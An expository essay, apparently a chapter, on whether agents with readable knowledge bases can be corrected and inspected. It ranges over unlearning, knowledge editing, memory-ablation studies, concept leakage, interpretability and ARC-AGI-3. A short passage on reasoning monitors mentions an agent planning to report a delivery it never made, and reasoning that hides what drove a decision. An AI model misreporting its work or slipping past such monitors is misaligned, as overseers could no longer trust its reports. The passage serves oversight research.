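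A model that no longer gives an answer may still have the information in its weights. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger took models that had undergone unlearning, retrained them on some of the removed facts, and tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first group. Most of the lost accuracy came back, so the methods had largely hidden the facts rather than erased them. This may not matter much for a delivery robot, but it does matter if the deleted knowledge is private or dangerous.

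### Models that look facts up

Instead of removing facts from the weights, one can try to keep them out from the start. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, designed a kind of model for this, now called a limited memory language model:

1. A language model goes through Wikipedia and marks specific facts. For "Napoleon was born on August 15th, 1769", it adds a lookup for Napoleon's birth date and stores the date in a database. The database has 54.6 million such rows.
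2. The new model trains on the marked text. It learns when to request a lookup and how to continue after the result, but training skips the result itself, so the model gets no reward for memorizing the date.
3. In use, the model writes a lookup when it needs a fact. A program finds the closest matching row and inserts its value, and the model continues from there.

Someone can correct Napoleon's birth date by changing the database row that holds it. When the largest model, with 382 million parameters, wrote short biographies, a reliable source supported 31.9% of its claims. The figure was 14.0% for an ordinary model trained on the same text and 34.0% for Llama 2 7B, which is about 18 times as large.

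A successor, *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), drops the fixed format of entity, relation and value. Its store holds short pieces of text, each linked to its source document, and the model searches with a vector instead of a written query. People can read the retrieved text but not the query. The Wikipedia store has about 240 million entries, and a larger one that adds other web pages has 2.2 billion. Because the program stores every marked piece of text, a fact that appears in ten articles has ten entries, and correcting it means changing all ten.

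Both teams also switched off the store to see what the models had memorized anyway. The *Co-LMLM* figures are for its 360-million-parameter version, which was trained partly on web pages.

| Model and test | Ordinary model | With the store | Store switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, claims in biographies | 14.0% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| First version, completing factual statements | 52.0% | 58.1% | 38.5% |
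| *Co-LMLM*, completing factual statements | 50.5% | 54.5% | 33.3% |
| *Co-LMLM*, hard factual questions | 1.3% | 21.7% | 0.5% |

The models clearly rely on the store for obscure facts, but without it they still completed a third or more of the factual statements. They could have guessed some of these, since "is an Indian ..." often continues with a common profession. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some factual knowledge stays in the weights.

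On TOFU, Zhao and colleagues deleted the rows for 5% of the authors without retraining the model. A statistical test then could not distinguish the model from one that had never learned about those authors, and its other answers did not get worse. Feldman and colleagues report the same for *Co-LMLM*. However, the authors in TOFU are invented, so the model could not have learned about them elsewhere. A real person's birthplace may also appear in sentences that the marking program missed, and deleting the row does not remove what the model learned from those sentences.

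Changing one row in a database does not update the rows that depend on it either. If one row gives door A's locking time and another says that A is unavailable for evening deliveries, correcting the time leaves the second row wrong. The database stores facts without the reasons for them, so truth maintenance would need an additional record of those reasons.

### When a model overrules the correction

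Most systems that retrieve text use an ordinary language model, whose weights still hold the old fact. The robot's model may retrieve the note "door A locks at 20:00" and still answer 18:00, because it was trained on thousands of examples with the old time. In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou gave language models retrieved passages with altered facts. The models often replaced their own correct answer with the wrong one from the passage, but less often when the altered fact was less plausible. Models may also be less likely to adopt a true correction if it sounds surprising.

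In *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, Jung, Lee and Lim (2026) try to overcome this problem with LightEdit, a system that selects the relevant correction from what it has retrieved and lowers the probability of the model's original answer while the model writes its reply. They report better results than existing methods for long series of edits. The drawback is that a wrong correction can also replace a right answer more easily, as could happen if the retrieved note came from the joke sign on door C.

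Limited memory models have less of this problem because training teaches them to copy what they retrieve. Feldman and colleagues analyzed wrong answers to questions about lesser-known subjects and found that the model had usually retrieved the wrong fact. Sometimes it had not searched at all, and it had rarely misused a correct fact. Forcing it to search before answering raised its scores by up to 9.3 percentage points. A correction is therefore more likely to fail because the model doesn't retrieve it than because the model misuses it.

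### Comparing the ways to make a correction

| Method | Cost per correction | Spread to consequences | Side effects | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Very high: up to 8 days on an H100 chip even for a model with 382 million parameters | Depends on whether the new training text reflects them | Any behavior may change | Only by testing answers |
| Weight editing | From 0.03 to 34 seconds of computing, depending on the method and model | Poor in the tests of 2023; often untested since | Related facts shift, and general ability can fall after thousands of edits | Only by testing answers |
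| Retrieval | Writing one note | The model has to work them out for each question | Few for unrelated questions, unless the search returns the wrong note | Anyone can read the note, but only tests show whether the model follows it |
| Explicit entries with recorded reasons | Writing one entry, after the work of recording reasons | Reaches every conclusion with a correct link | A false link can remove a good conclusion | Anyone can read the entry and follow its links |

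The effort needed to correct explicit entries and to edit weights is not fully comparable, because most of the work for explicit entries comes before the correction. Somebody has to build the store and record which conclusions depend on which entries, and this may not be worthwhile if corrections are rare. Weight editing needs no such preparation and works in a system that cannot search a store while it runs. It is a reasonable choice for a batch of isolated facts, provided that someone tests the system on reworded questions and related facts afterwards.

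Editing the weights is a poor choice for a rule that many plans depend on, such as the time at which all the badge doors lock, because an engineer would have to list the rule's consequences and edit each one. The edited weights also keep no record of who made the change or why. Gao and colleagues argue that a model's parameters should therefore never be the only authoritative copy of any knowledge. An engineer can still write a fact into the weights for speed, but should keep the original entry, with its source and date, so that whoever makes the next correction can work from it.

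## What reading the knowledge base shows and what stays hidden

An entry with its source and date gives people something to read, but reading it explains an agent's behavior only if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

- Can a person read the entry?
- Does it mean what it appears to mean?
- Did it produce the output?

Nobody can read a knowledge base stored as vectors. The delivery robot's entry "door A is locked" is readable, but the robot may write it whenever the door doesn't move, including when it is only jammed. And even if door A is locked, the robot may have gone through door C for some other reason.

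### Testing whether an entry produced the output

The basic test of whether an entry affects the agent's output is to delete it and run the agent again. One comparison is usually enough for a reasoner that chains rules, because it gives the same output each time. A language model's output can vary between runs, so the experimenter has to run the agent many times both with and without the entry. Deleting an entry also shortens the text the model receives, which may itself change the output. In a better experiment, the experimenter also replaces the entry with an irrelevant one of similar length, and separately changes the original entry's content to see whether the output changes to match.

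Suppose three robots each have the note "door A locks at 18:00" in their stores, and at 18:45 all three take the route through C. The table shows what each robot does when someone changes the note.

| Stored note | Robot that uses the note | Robot whose weights already hold "18:00" | Robot that avoids A whenever it has any note |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Door A locks at 18:00" | C | C | C |
| Deleted | A | C | A |
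| Replaced with a note about the coffee machine | A | C | C |
| Changed to "door A locks at 20:00" | A | C | C |

Deletion alone cannot distinguish the robot that uses the note from the one that reacts to any note at all.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) shows why such controls matter. It tests systems that control robots from camera images and instructions. Altering a learned memory changed the outcomes, but so did a control that altered a stored number by the smallest amount the computer could represent. The changed outcomes therefore don't show that the system relied on a particular fact. In another test, agents made the right choice every time with full memory and 53% of the time without memory. The agents with full memory still completed only 74% of the tasks because they failed at other steps. Measuring the choice that the entry should affect is therefore better than looking only at whether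 the agent succeeds.

### What happened when researchers changed agents' memories

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, made changes like these to four kinds of agent that learn from experience, using 13 language models. The agents' memories included full records of earlier attempts and short lessons drawn from them. The agents clearly depended on the full records. In one test on text-based household tasks, replacing human-curated records with irrelevant ones lowered the score from 78.4 to 47.8. Replacing the lessons with strings of symbols lowered it only to 77.6.

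An agent that received only lessons did worse on all four groups of web tasks when the lessons were removed, but corrupting them or replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols made little difference. It seemed to react more to having notes than to their content, like the robot in the last column. Someone who read every lesson and saw that the agent does better with them could therefore still be wrong about why they help.

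Some of these results are less surprising than they look, because the corruption replaced only a few words in each lesson and many lessons were generic, such as advice to look up the exact name when search results are ambiguous. A capable model might do that anyway. Success rates can also stay the same while individual choices change. These points do not explain why strings of symbols worked about as well as real lessons. On two sets of questions that required several facts, even the full records made little difference, probably because the model already knew enough to answer.

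Specific notes can have a much larger effect. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) had six language models answer questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, varying a note about the user while keeping the questions and search results fixed. A note that the user preferred a certain publisher raised the share of answers citing that publisher among the first three sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. Notes that the user was a Republican or distrusted mainstream media shifted citations to the political right. The note about distrust also raised citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy claims by 6.3 points. That note was easy to read, but a reader would have had difficulty predicting this effect from it.

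Agents also follow specific notes that are wrong. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) ran web-browsing agents on the same tasks with and without a plausible but wrong note. Depending on the model, the agents followed the note at the first step in 63% to 72% of cases. In the cases where Qwen3.5-27B followed it, the note reduced the model's success rate from 49.0% to 23.5%. The weakest model's rate in such cases fell by only about 2 percentage points, but it was just 23.4% without the note. Notes about other tasks on the same website changed success rates by no more than 3 points. Chen and colleagues chose tasks on which memory was known to matter, so the losses would probably be smaller on ordinary tasks.

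Agents thus seem to use notes that give them something specific to do but make little use of general advice. *Decision Context* (2026) reports that agents follow notes worded as instructions more consistently than notes that describe past corrections. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent test its notes by comparing its behavior with a note, without it and with an altered version, and keep only the notes that improve its response.

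#### Judging from the record alone

Repeated runs are expensive, so some researchers look for signs in past runs that agents used their memory. Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, had a language model judge 8,000 recorded attempts to fix software by agents with three memory systems. Most of the entries the agents received were irrelevant, and the agents made no visible use of 51% to 80% of the relevant ones, depending on the system. This may explain why their success rates stayed within 0.4 points of those of agents without memory. Of the 714 entries that agents did act on, the judge rated 421 as helpful and 16 as harmful, and could not determine the effect of 213.

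This method takes fewer resources than a deletion test but cannot show what the agent would have done without the entry. It may also miss weak influences. In an example from *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a user asks for resources on Indian classical music. The agent recommends suitable ones but still links them to the user's old interest in Pacific Island rhythms. *MemoSync* (2026), a tool that shows programmers how their coding agent used each note, has a category called "no visible effect", which leaves open whether there was a hidden one.

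Knowing which note an agent followed is most useful when someone can check the note. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, examined 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three without memory. A language model judge traced 52% of them to a note the agent had followed. One such note stated that a household task was finished once an object was next to a lit lamp, although the run it came from showed otherwise. The failure rate on tasks the agent could normally solve fell from 6.5% to 4.5% when it was able to consult the original runs and was prompted to do so if a note was doubtful.

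### MYCIN's rules and their missing reasons

MYCIN, the medical program from the 1970s, did well on two of the three questions. Its rules were readable, and it could list the ones that had produced a conclusion. TEIRESIAS used that list to help experts find mistakes. But people didn't always understand the rules they could read.

William Clancey joined the project in 1975 and was soon puzzled by a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he recalls writing an essay that April on why such a simple rule was so hard to understand. The reason for the rule is that tetracycline binds to growing bones and teeth and can leave permanent stains on the teeth. The rule left out both this fact and the judgment that stained teeth are bad enough to justify avoiding the drug. A doctor has to know both to see that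 the rule should be broken if no other drug will save the child's life.

Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, analyzed what such rules left out:

- **Support** is the knowledge that justifies a rule. For example, a rule for combining carbenicillin with an aminoglycoside did not mention that these antibiotics reinforce each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections.
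- **Structure** is how the facts in a rule relate to each other. One rule checked that the patient was over 17 before it checked for alcoholism. The age had no direct bearing on the diagnosis, but the check stopped MYCIN from asking whether small children were alcoholics.
- **Strategy** is the plan for approaching a case, such as which possibilities to consider first. MYCIN's programmers had partly built this into the order of a rule's conditions, where a reader could easily miss it.

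These gaps became a practical problem when Clancey built GUIDON, a program for teaching students from MYCIN's rules. Students needed the reasons and the plan, which GUIDON could not get from the rules. His later program NEOMYCIN therefore stored the diagnostic procedure separately.

An entry can have all five of Gao and colleagues' fields and still leave out the reason for its rule. If the robot's entry on badge doors gives the guard's list as its source, a reader can see where the rule came from, but not that the doors lock at 18:00 because the receptionist goes home then. A reader who knew that would know to check the rule when the receptionist's hours change.

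However, giving the agent the reasons may not help it. When *Decision Context* added a one-sentence justification to each rule, agents followed the rules no better, and sometimes slightly worse. An agent could keep the reasons in the store for the people who maintain it but leave them out of the language model's prompt.

### Concept bottleneck models and leakage

MYCIN's rules left things out, whereas a concept bottleneck model can add information that its labels do not show. This type of neural network first predicts a list of named concepts from an image, then predicts the answer from those concepts. For example, it might predict from a photograph that a door has a badge reader and that it is evening, and conclude that the door is locked. If it has missed the reader, a person can correct that concept and the answer will change.

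Pang Wei Koh and colleagues named and tested concept bottleneck models in 2020. Their models graded arthritis in knee X-rays using concepts such as bone spurs, and identified birds using concepts such as wing color. They were about as accurate as ordinary networks, and their answers improved when the researchers replaced wrongly predicted concepts with the true values. This was good evidence that the concepts affected the output, but later work showed that a predicted concept can contain information its name doesn't describe.

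The model usually expresses each concept as a number between 0 and 1. Suppose all the doors in a test have badge readers and half of them are locked. The model could learn to give the concept "has a badge reader" a value of 0.9 for locked doors and 0.8 for open ones. A person would read both values as "yes", but the second stage can use the difference to tell which doors are locked. This is called leakage. If a user sees 0.8 for an open door and sets it to 1 to confirm the reader, the model may wrongly classify the door as locked, even though the user's correction was accurate.

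*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example of leakage in which a model encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young", because the team helps it predict that a person is male. Leakage does not lower accuracy, so ordinary tests don't reveal it.

One way of measuring leakage compares how much the predicted concept and the true concept reveal about the answer:

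leakage = I(ĉ; Y) − I(c; Y)

Here c is the concept's true value, ĉ is the model's prediction, Y is the answer and I is mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity gives about another. In the door example, the true concept gives no information about which doors are locked, because every door has a reader. The predicted concept identifies the locked doors exactly, which takes one bit of information, so the leakage is one bit. In practice researchers have to estimate these quantities, and Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that the stability of their measure depended on the type of classifier used for the estimate.

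*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs using this measure and a similar measure of what concepts reveal about each other. The figures come from one training run per design.

| Design | Extra information about the answer | Extra information about other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Basic concept bottleneck (CBM) | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embeddings (CEM) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concepts (ProbCBM) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
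| Energy-based (ECBM) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

CEM represents concepts with vectors, which have more room for extra information than single numbers. ECBM scores near zero on leakage because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so its concepts don't explain the answer. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes a related problem in models with a side channel, where the second stage receives information about the image that bypasses the named concepts.

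#### Remedies

The simplest fix is to round each concept to yes or no before the second stage, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains. In the door example, 0.8 and 0.9 both become 1, which removes the hidden difference. But rounding may make the model less accurate if its list of concepts leaves out something the answer depends on.

*Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, random concepts preserve enough information to separate the classes once there are roughly as many of them as numbers in the network's representation of the image. A model with hundreds of concepts could therefore be accurate even if their names meant nothing. The paper's remedy is a tree of smaller decisions, each using only a few concepts. A tree with 20 decision points would need about 20 times as many random concepts to get the same effect.

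A knowledge base could also carry hidden information if designers trained the component that writes entries together with the one that reads them. The robot might learn to write "door A is locked" when the corridor is empty and "A is locked" when the corridor is crowded, and then choose routes based on the wording. An experimenter could test for this by rewording the entries without changing their meaning. If the robot's routes change, it is using information in the wording that a human reader would miss.

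### What no entry records

Even without leakage, much of the agent is not in the knowledge base. For example, a neural network may turn a camera image into the entry "door A is locked". The entry can record the image and the time, but not why the network classified the door as locked. The network may have learned to associate dim corridors with locked doors, in which case a failed bulb could lead it to label an unlocked door as locked.

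The language model that writes the entries also selects what to leave out. If it predicted that a door would be locked and never records that the door was open, the knowledge base will look consistent and show no sign of the omission. A person can find such gaps only by comparing the entries with the original observations. The language model that reads the entries adds knowledge from its own weights, so its answer may depend on information that no entry contains.

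The number of entries also limits how much a person can inspect. Reading a million entries at ten seconds each would take about 2,800 hours, or well over a year of full-time work. Gao and colleagues cite automatically built graphs with more than 900 million nodes and 5.9 billion links. Reading the links alone at that speed would take about 8,200 years of full-time work. Ten seconds is also too short to check whether most entries are true, and reading entries one at a time would miss many contradictions between them, since a million entries form about 500 billion pairs.

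Sampling gives a rough idea of quality. If a reviewer checks 300 random entries and finds no mistakes, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all entries are wrong. But that could still mean almost 10,000 wrong entries in a store of a million, and her chance of finding a particular planted entry is 0.03%. It makes more sense to start with the entries that many conclusions depend on and those behind recent important decisions. A bad entry that matters only in a rare emergency could still escape review.

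### Looking inside networks and reading their reasoning

Other methods can reveal some of what the knowledge base does not. Interpretability researchers try to read a network's internal representations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They often use a probe, a small program trained to predict a fact from those numbers. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used probes to recover the locations of places from the internal representations of language models.

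A probe might detect that the robot's language model still represents door A as locking at 18:00 after someone has changed the entry to 20:00. It might also show that the vision network reacts to dim light rather than the lock. Searching the knowledge base could not reveal either problem, because neither is recorded there.

The three questions apply to these methods too. Researchers may misread what an internal feature stands for, and a probe can find information that the network never uses. Researchers therefore also need to change the representation and check whether the output changes accordingly. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) tries to detect false memories from how an agent's internal state responds to a changed situation. Removing the predictions of how the state should respond lowered the detection score to between 0.45 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

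Posner and colleagues describe a mixed record for interpretability in science. Researchers have found features for known binding sites in networks trained on proteins, but networks that accurately predicted the paths of planets had not learned Newton's laws. Posner and colleagues object that such methods interpret the model and not the world. This is a serious limitation for a scientist looking for new laws, but it matters much less to a person overseeing an agent, who wants to know what the agent represents, whether or not it is true.

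A monitor of written reasoning reads the steps that a language model writes before it acts. It can catch a plan that the agent never stores, such as reporting a delivery without making it. It can also show which note the agent considered. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent had to find the refund for a canceled order. In its reasoning, the agent cited a stored tip against opening an order's details when the total was already visible, then gave the wrong amount. Someone reading only the store would have seen the tip but not its link to this mistake.

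A model's written reasoning may leave out what drove a decision, and the model can reach an answer without writing down every step. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitoring had become less reliable for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. A deletion test is a useful check on what a monitor finds because it does not depend on the agent's account of itself.

A knowledge base has an advantage over both methods because people can search it for every entry about door A before the agent acts. They can also correct any wrong entry they find, whereas if they use a probe or a monitor to trace a mistake to the language model's weights, they still need one of the repairs described in the previous section.

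## Performance against end-to-end systems

Even if people can find and correct an agent's mistakes, the agent is still a poor choice if it makes far more of them than an end-to-end system would. But it might make fewer, since an agent with a separate world model may need much less data to learn.

### Why a separate world model might need less data

Suppose the robot's building has 50 rooms. A trip can go from any room to any other, starting in any of 24 hours, so there are 58,800 questions about the best route. A system that learned each answer separately would have to try them all. The robot with a knowledge base needs only the floor plan, the route times and the refined door rule, which took 15 bits to write. It can then work out every answer while charging.

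Bengio and colleagues use this argument to support Scientist AI. They claim that describing how the world works takes much less information than answering questions about it. An agent needs real observations only to identify the right description. After that, it can train on simulations, as Scientist AI's inference machine would.

The main example is the board game Go. Its nine rules fit on a page of code, but nobody can compute perfect play, and playing at human level or above takes a comparatively large neural network. A network that imitates experts can learn only from games that people have played. DeepMind's AlphaGo became superhuman by also learning from games it generated using the rules.

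This saves observations but not computation. AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. The comparison with 58,800 separate answers is also unfair to end-to-end systems, because neural networks generalize too. After enough evening trips, a network may encode something like the door rule in its weights and apply it to routes it has never tried. A world model is also short only if the world is regular. If 100 doors each locked at an arbitrary hour, the robot would need about 460 bits to record the hours, and no general rule would shorten that record.

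Bengio and colleagues also point out that people write about as well as ChatGPT after reading far less text. This shows that more efficient learning is possible, but it doesn't show that people learn efficiently because they have a separate world model.

The biggest weakness of the Go example is that the programmers already knew the rules. Bengio and colleagues concede that model-based methods have generally been less successful when the system has to learn the world model. They suggest that earlier models may not have been rich enough, and that suitable methods for probabilistic inference are recent. WorldCoder and PoE-World learned their models from little data, but only in a few small games.

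### EMPA against people and deep reinforcement learning

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger test in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, comparing an agent called EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple video games. Every object appeared as a plain colored block, so players couldn't recognize a key or a monster by its looks and had to find out what each color did.

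EMPA learns a readable description of each game that lists the kinds of objects, what happens when two kinds touch, and what wins or loses the game.

1. EMPA scores possible descriptions by how well they explain what it has seen.
2. It looks for kinds of object that it has never seen touch, and plans how to bring them together.
3. It simulates future moves with the most probable description and breaks distant goals into smaller ones, such as fetching a key before going to the exit.

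A game with ten kinds of object has more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible descriptions. Singling one out takes about 125 bits, so in principle 125 well-chosen yes-or-no observations could be enough. This helps explain how EMPA can learn a game in a few hundred steps.

The main comparison was with DDQN, a model-free form of deep reinforcement learning. It had up to a million steps per game.

| Game | People and EMPA | DDQN |
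|---|---|---|
| Bait: push boxes into holes to reach a key | EMPA wins all five levels in under 1,000 steps, as fast as the median person | Wins two levels in 250,000 steps, then no more |
| Zelda: fetch a key while avoiding monsters | Win within 500 steps | Wins four levels in 100,000 steps, but never the fifth |
| Zelda with three keys | Win within 2,000 steps | Reaches the third level after 800,000 steps and gets no further |
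| Butterflies: catch them before they touch all the cocoons | EMPA wins all five levels within 1,000 steps, like the best people | Wins four levels in as few as 20,000 steps, but never the fifth |

Tsividis and colleagues measured learning efficiency as

(levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken)

A player who wins all five levels in 1,000 steps gets an efficiency score of 0.005, about 1,600 times the score of a player who wins two of the five in 250,000 steps. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. Rainbow, a more advanced method of the same kind, did no better on average.

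Tsividis and colleagues do not present the comparison between EMPA and DDQN as a fair contest. DDQN starts with no knowledge of games and moves at random for the first 1,000 steps, by which time most people have finished. EMPA starts with a lot of knowledge, and it receives a list of objects and their positions, so it does not have to interpret an image. It also describes the games in a restricted version of the language they are programmed in, so a nearly correct description is almost always available. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work as well in an environment that fits EMPA's language less closely.

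EMPA's performance depended on its exploration and planning as well as its readable model. With random exploration instead of planned exploration, it failed badly at games that require a long sequence of steps before anything useful happens. Removing parts of the planner also made it fail on many games, at rates comparable to DDQN's.

### MuZero's unreadable world model

DDQN has no world model, so its results can't show whether a world model has to be readable. DeepMind's MuZero, published in 2020, suggests that it doesn't. MuZero plans with a world model that it learns end to end, using three connected functions:

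1. The first turns the current position into a long list of numbers.
2. The second takes this list and a possible move, and predicts the reward and a new list.
3. The third estimates from a list how good the situation is and which moves are worth considering.

MuZero's search uses three learned functions to look several moves ahead. Training adjusts them together to improve their predictions of rewards, values and good moves. As Rodionov (2026) notes in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, MuZero does not have to reconstruct the complete observation. Its training doesn't require the numbers inside the model to show where the pieces are, so a person can't read the rules of chess from them.

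MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, even though only AlphaZero's search uses the exact rules. MuZero also set a record on 57 Atari games. Bengio and colleagues write that every end-to-end training approach is model-free, but MuZero is a counterexample unless a world model must consist of explicit hypotheses. Chu and colleagues cite MuZero and the Dreamer family of systems as evidence that planning with such internal models can match or exceed model-free methods.

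MuZero set its Atari record using 20 billion frames of play per game. In 2021 a more efficient version, EfficientZero, outscored people on the median Atari game after about two hours of play, so an agent can learn from little data without readable entries. But even with 20 billion frames, MuZero scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where PoE-World reached the first key within a few thousand steps. Tsividis and colleagues did not test EMPA against MuZero, so it is unclear how much of EMPA's advantage came from having an explicit model and how much from the knowledge its designers built in.

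### The bitter lesson and the decline of expert systems

Many researchers distrust built-in knowledge because of what Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, called "the bitter lesson" in a 2019 essay. He argued that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps at first but later holds progress back, and that general methods that can use more computing eventually overtake these programs. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a major image recognition contest in 2012, for instance, the neural network AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3%, while the best competitor, which relied on hand-designed features, had 26.2%.

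Expert systems only partly fit this pattern, because some worked well. In a blind evaluation published in 1979, specialists rated 65% of MYCIN's treatment recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for members of Stanford's medical faculty. But doctors never used it routinely, partly because a consultation took about half an hour of typing.

The rule-based systems that companies used were expensive to maintain. Digital Equipment Corporation's XCON, which worked out the parts each computer order needed, had more than 6,000 rules by 1987, and its engineers had to change about half of them every year. Writing knowledge-base entries by hand was slow, as Cyc's history shows. Rule-based programs also tended to fail abruptly on cases their programmers had not foreseen, and they couldn't learn from their mistakes or interpret images and speech without much more work. As data and computing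 became cheaper, systems that learned from examples avoided much of this labor.

These problems arise mostly because people have to write the knowledge, but an agent can learn explicit entries itself. The Gradient's *Strong AI Requires Autonomous Building of Composable Models* accepts that decades of work have shown that intelligent behavior needs more models than people can program, and concludes that machines must learn and combine these models. Sutton himself named search and learning as the two methods that scale with computing. A chess program searches using the rules of chess, which are an exact, readable world model, so his lesson is compatible with explicit knowledge.

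However, designers still tend to build in the language that these agents use to write entries. EMPA, for example, can learn only the kinds of interaction that its language includes. The Gradient's essay argues that no single catalog of concepts can serve every purpose, because something like gasoline is a fuel, a taxable item and a cause of climate change. WorldCoder's Python is far less restrictive than EMPA's language, but no one has yet shown that learned explicit models improve as much as neural networks do with more computing power.

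### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests whether an AI system can learn how an unfamiliar world works. It consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. Systems score higher if they use fewer actions. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the formula squares the ratio of the human baseline's action count to the system's, so a system that completes a level with twice as many actions as the baseline gets only a quarter of the credit.

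Every leading model scored below 1% at the launch. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports on an analysis of 160 runs by two later models, which also scored below 1%. The most common failure was noticing separate effects without combining them. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 identified by its sixth step that one action rotates a container and another pours paint, which are observations a learner would store. It never did the thinker's job of combining them to conclude that it had to line up the bucket before pouring.

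#### Two scores for the same model

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September 2026 the model had scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the program that passes information between the model and the game. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward notes that it selects and that people can read. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders can't see, and condenses long histories.

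| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both setups used the same model weights, so what an agent keeps outside its weights can greatly affect its scores. The higher scores came from stored state that people can't read, so they are not evidence that a readable knowledge base helps.

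It isn't good evidence against one either, because the harnesses differ in more than readability. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing old material raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. A fair test of readability would have to give an agent the same information in readable and unreadable form.

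Astra's visible notes contained a compact world model. They recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next, in a shorthand Astra invented. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colored mechanisms. A person who knows the game can work this out, but the notes are much harder to read than the robot's entries.

#### Agents that have to build an explicit model

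Some ARC-AGI-3 agents keep their world model as a program and test it on recorded play, as WorldCoder does. *OPINE-World* (2026) does this and separates acting from writing the program. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026), an agent checked and simplified such a program and used it to plan. It solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12% on average.

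That result doesn't show which parts of the design helped, so Rodionov then tested four versions of a simpler agent. The first only had to keep a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain a program that simulated it. The third was regularly told to simplify the program. The fourth also had a fixed format for the program and tools to check that it reproduced every recorded observation exactly.

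| Model and reasoning effort | Text only | Plus program | Plus simplifying | Plus fixed format and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

The full version came first every time, sometimes narrowly, but it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many price-weighted tokens as the text version. GPT-5.5 did worse when it was required to maintain a program but had no checks, perhaps because maintaining the program took effort away from playing. A better model or more reasoning effort often mattered more than the choice of version. In a follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text version completed every level and scored 96.0%, compared with 98.8% for the full version.

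These are single runs on public games, which may be in the training data of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol because both models came out after the games. All four versions kept a readable description and could write temporary code, so the experiment compares several kinds of explicit model and does not show how an agent would perform without one.

Capable models now often build such programs without being told to. *PRO-LONG* (2026) lets an agent use code to search a complete log of its actions and observations. One agent wrote a script to replay the log and check whether its model of the game predicted each board. PRO-LONG scored within 2 to 4 points of the strongest earlier harnesses while using 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens. When ARC Prize tested Astra with PRO-LONG, Astra wrote separate programs for mazes, combat and moving guards, and another to compare its predictions with what happened.

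A harness designed for particular games can be useless on others. With a handmade harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. General-purpose components don't always help either. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes a winning competition entry whose best run had all its additional components switched off.

### Self-driving cars

Driving is a harder test because a car must work from raw sensor data, and mistakes can kill people. A traditional self-driving system is a chain of modules. One turns sensor data into a list of objects, such as a cyclist 20 meters ahead. Another predicts where the objects will go, and a third plans the car's path. After a near miss, an engineer can check whether the system failed to detect the cyclist or detected her but predicted her path incorrectly.

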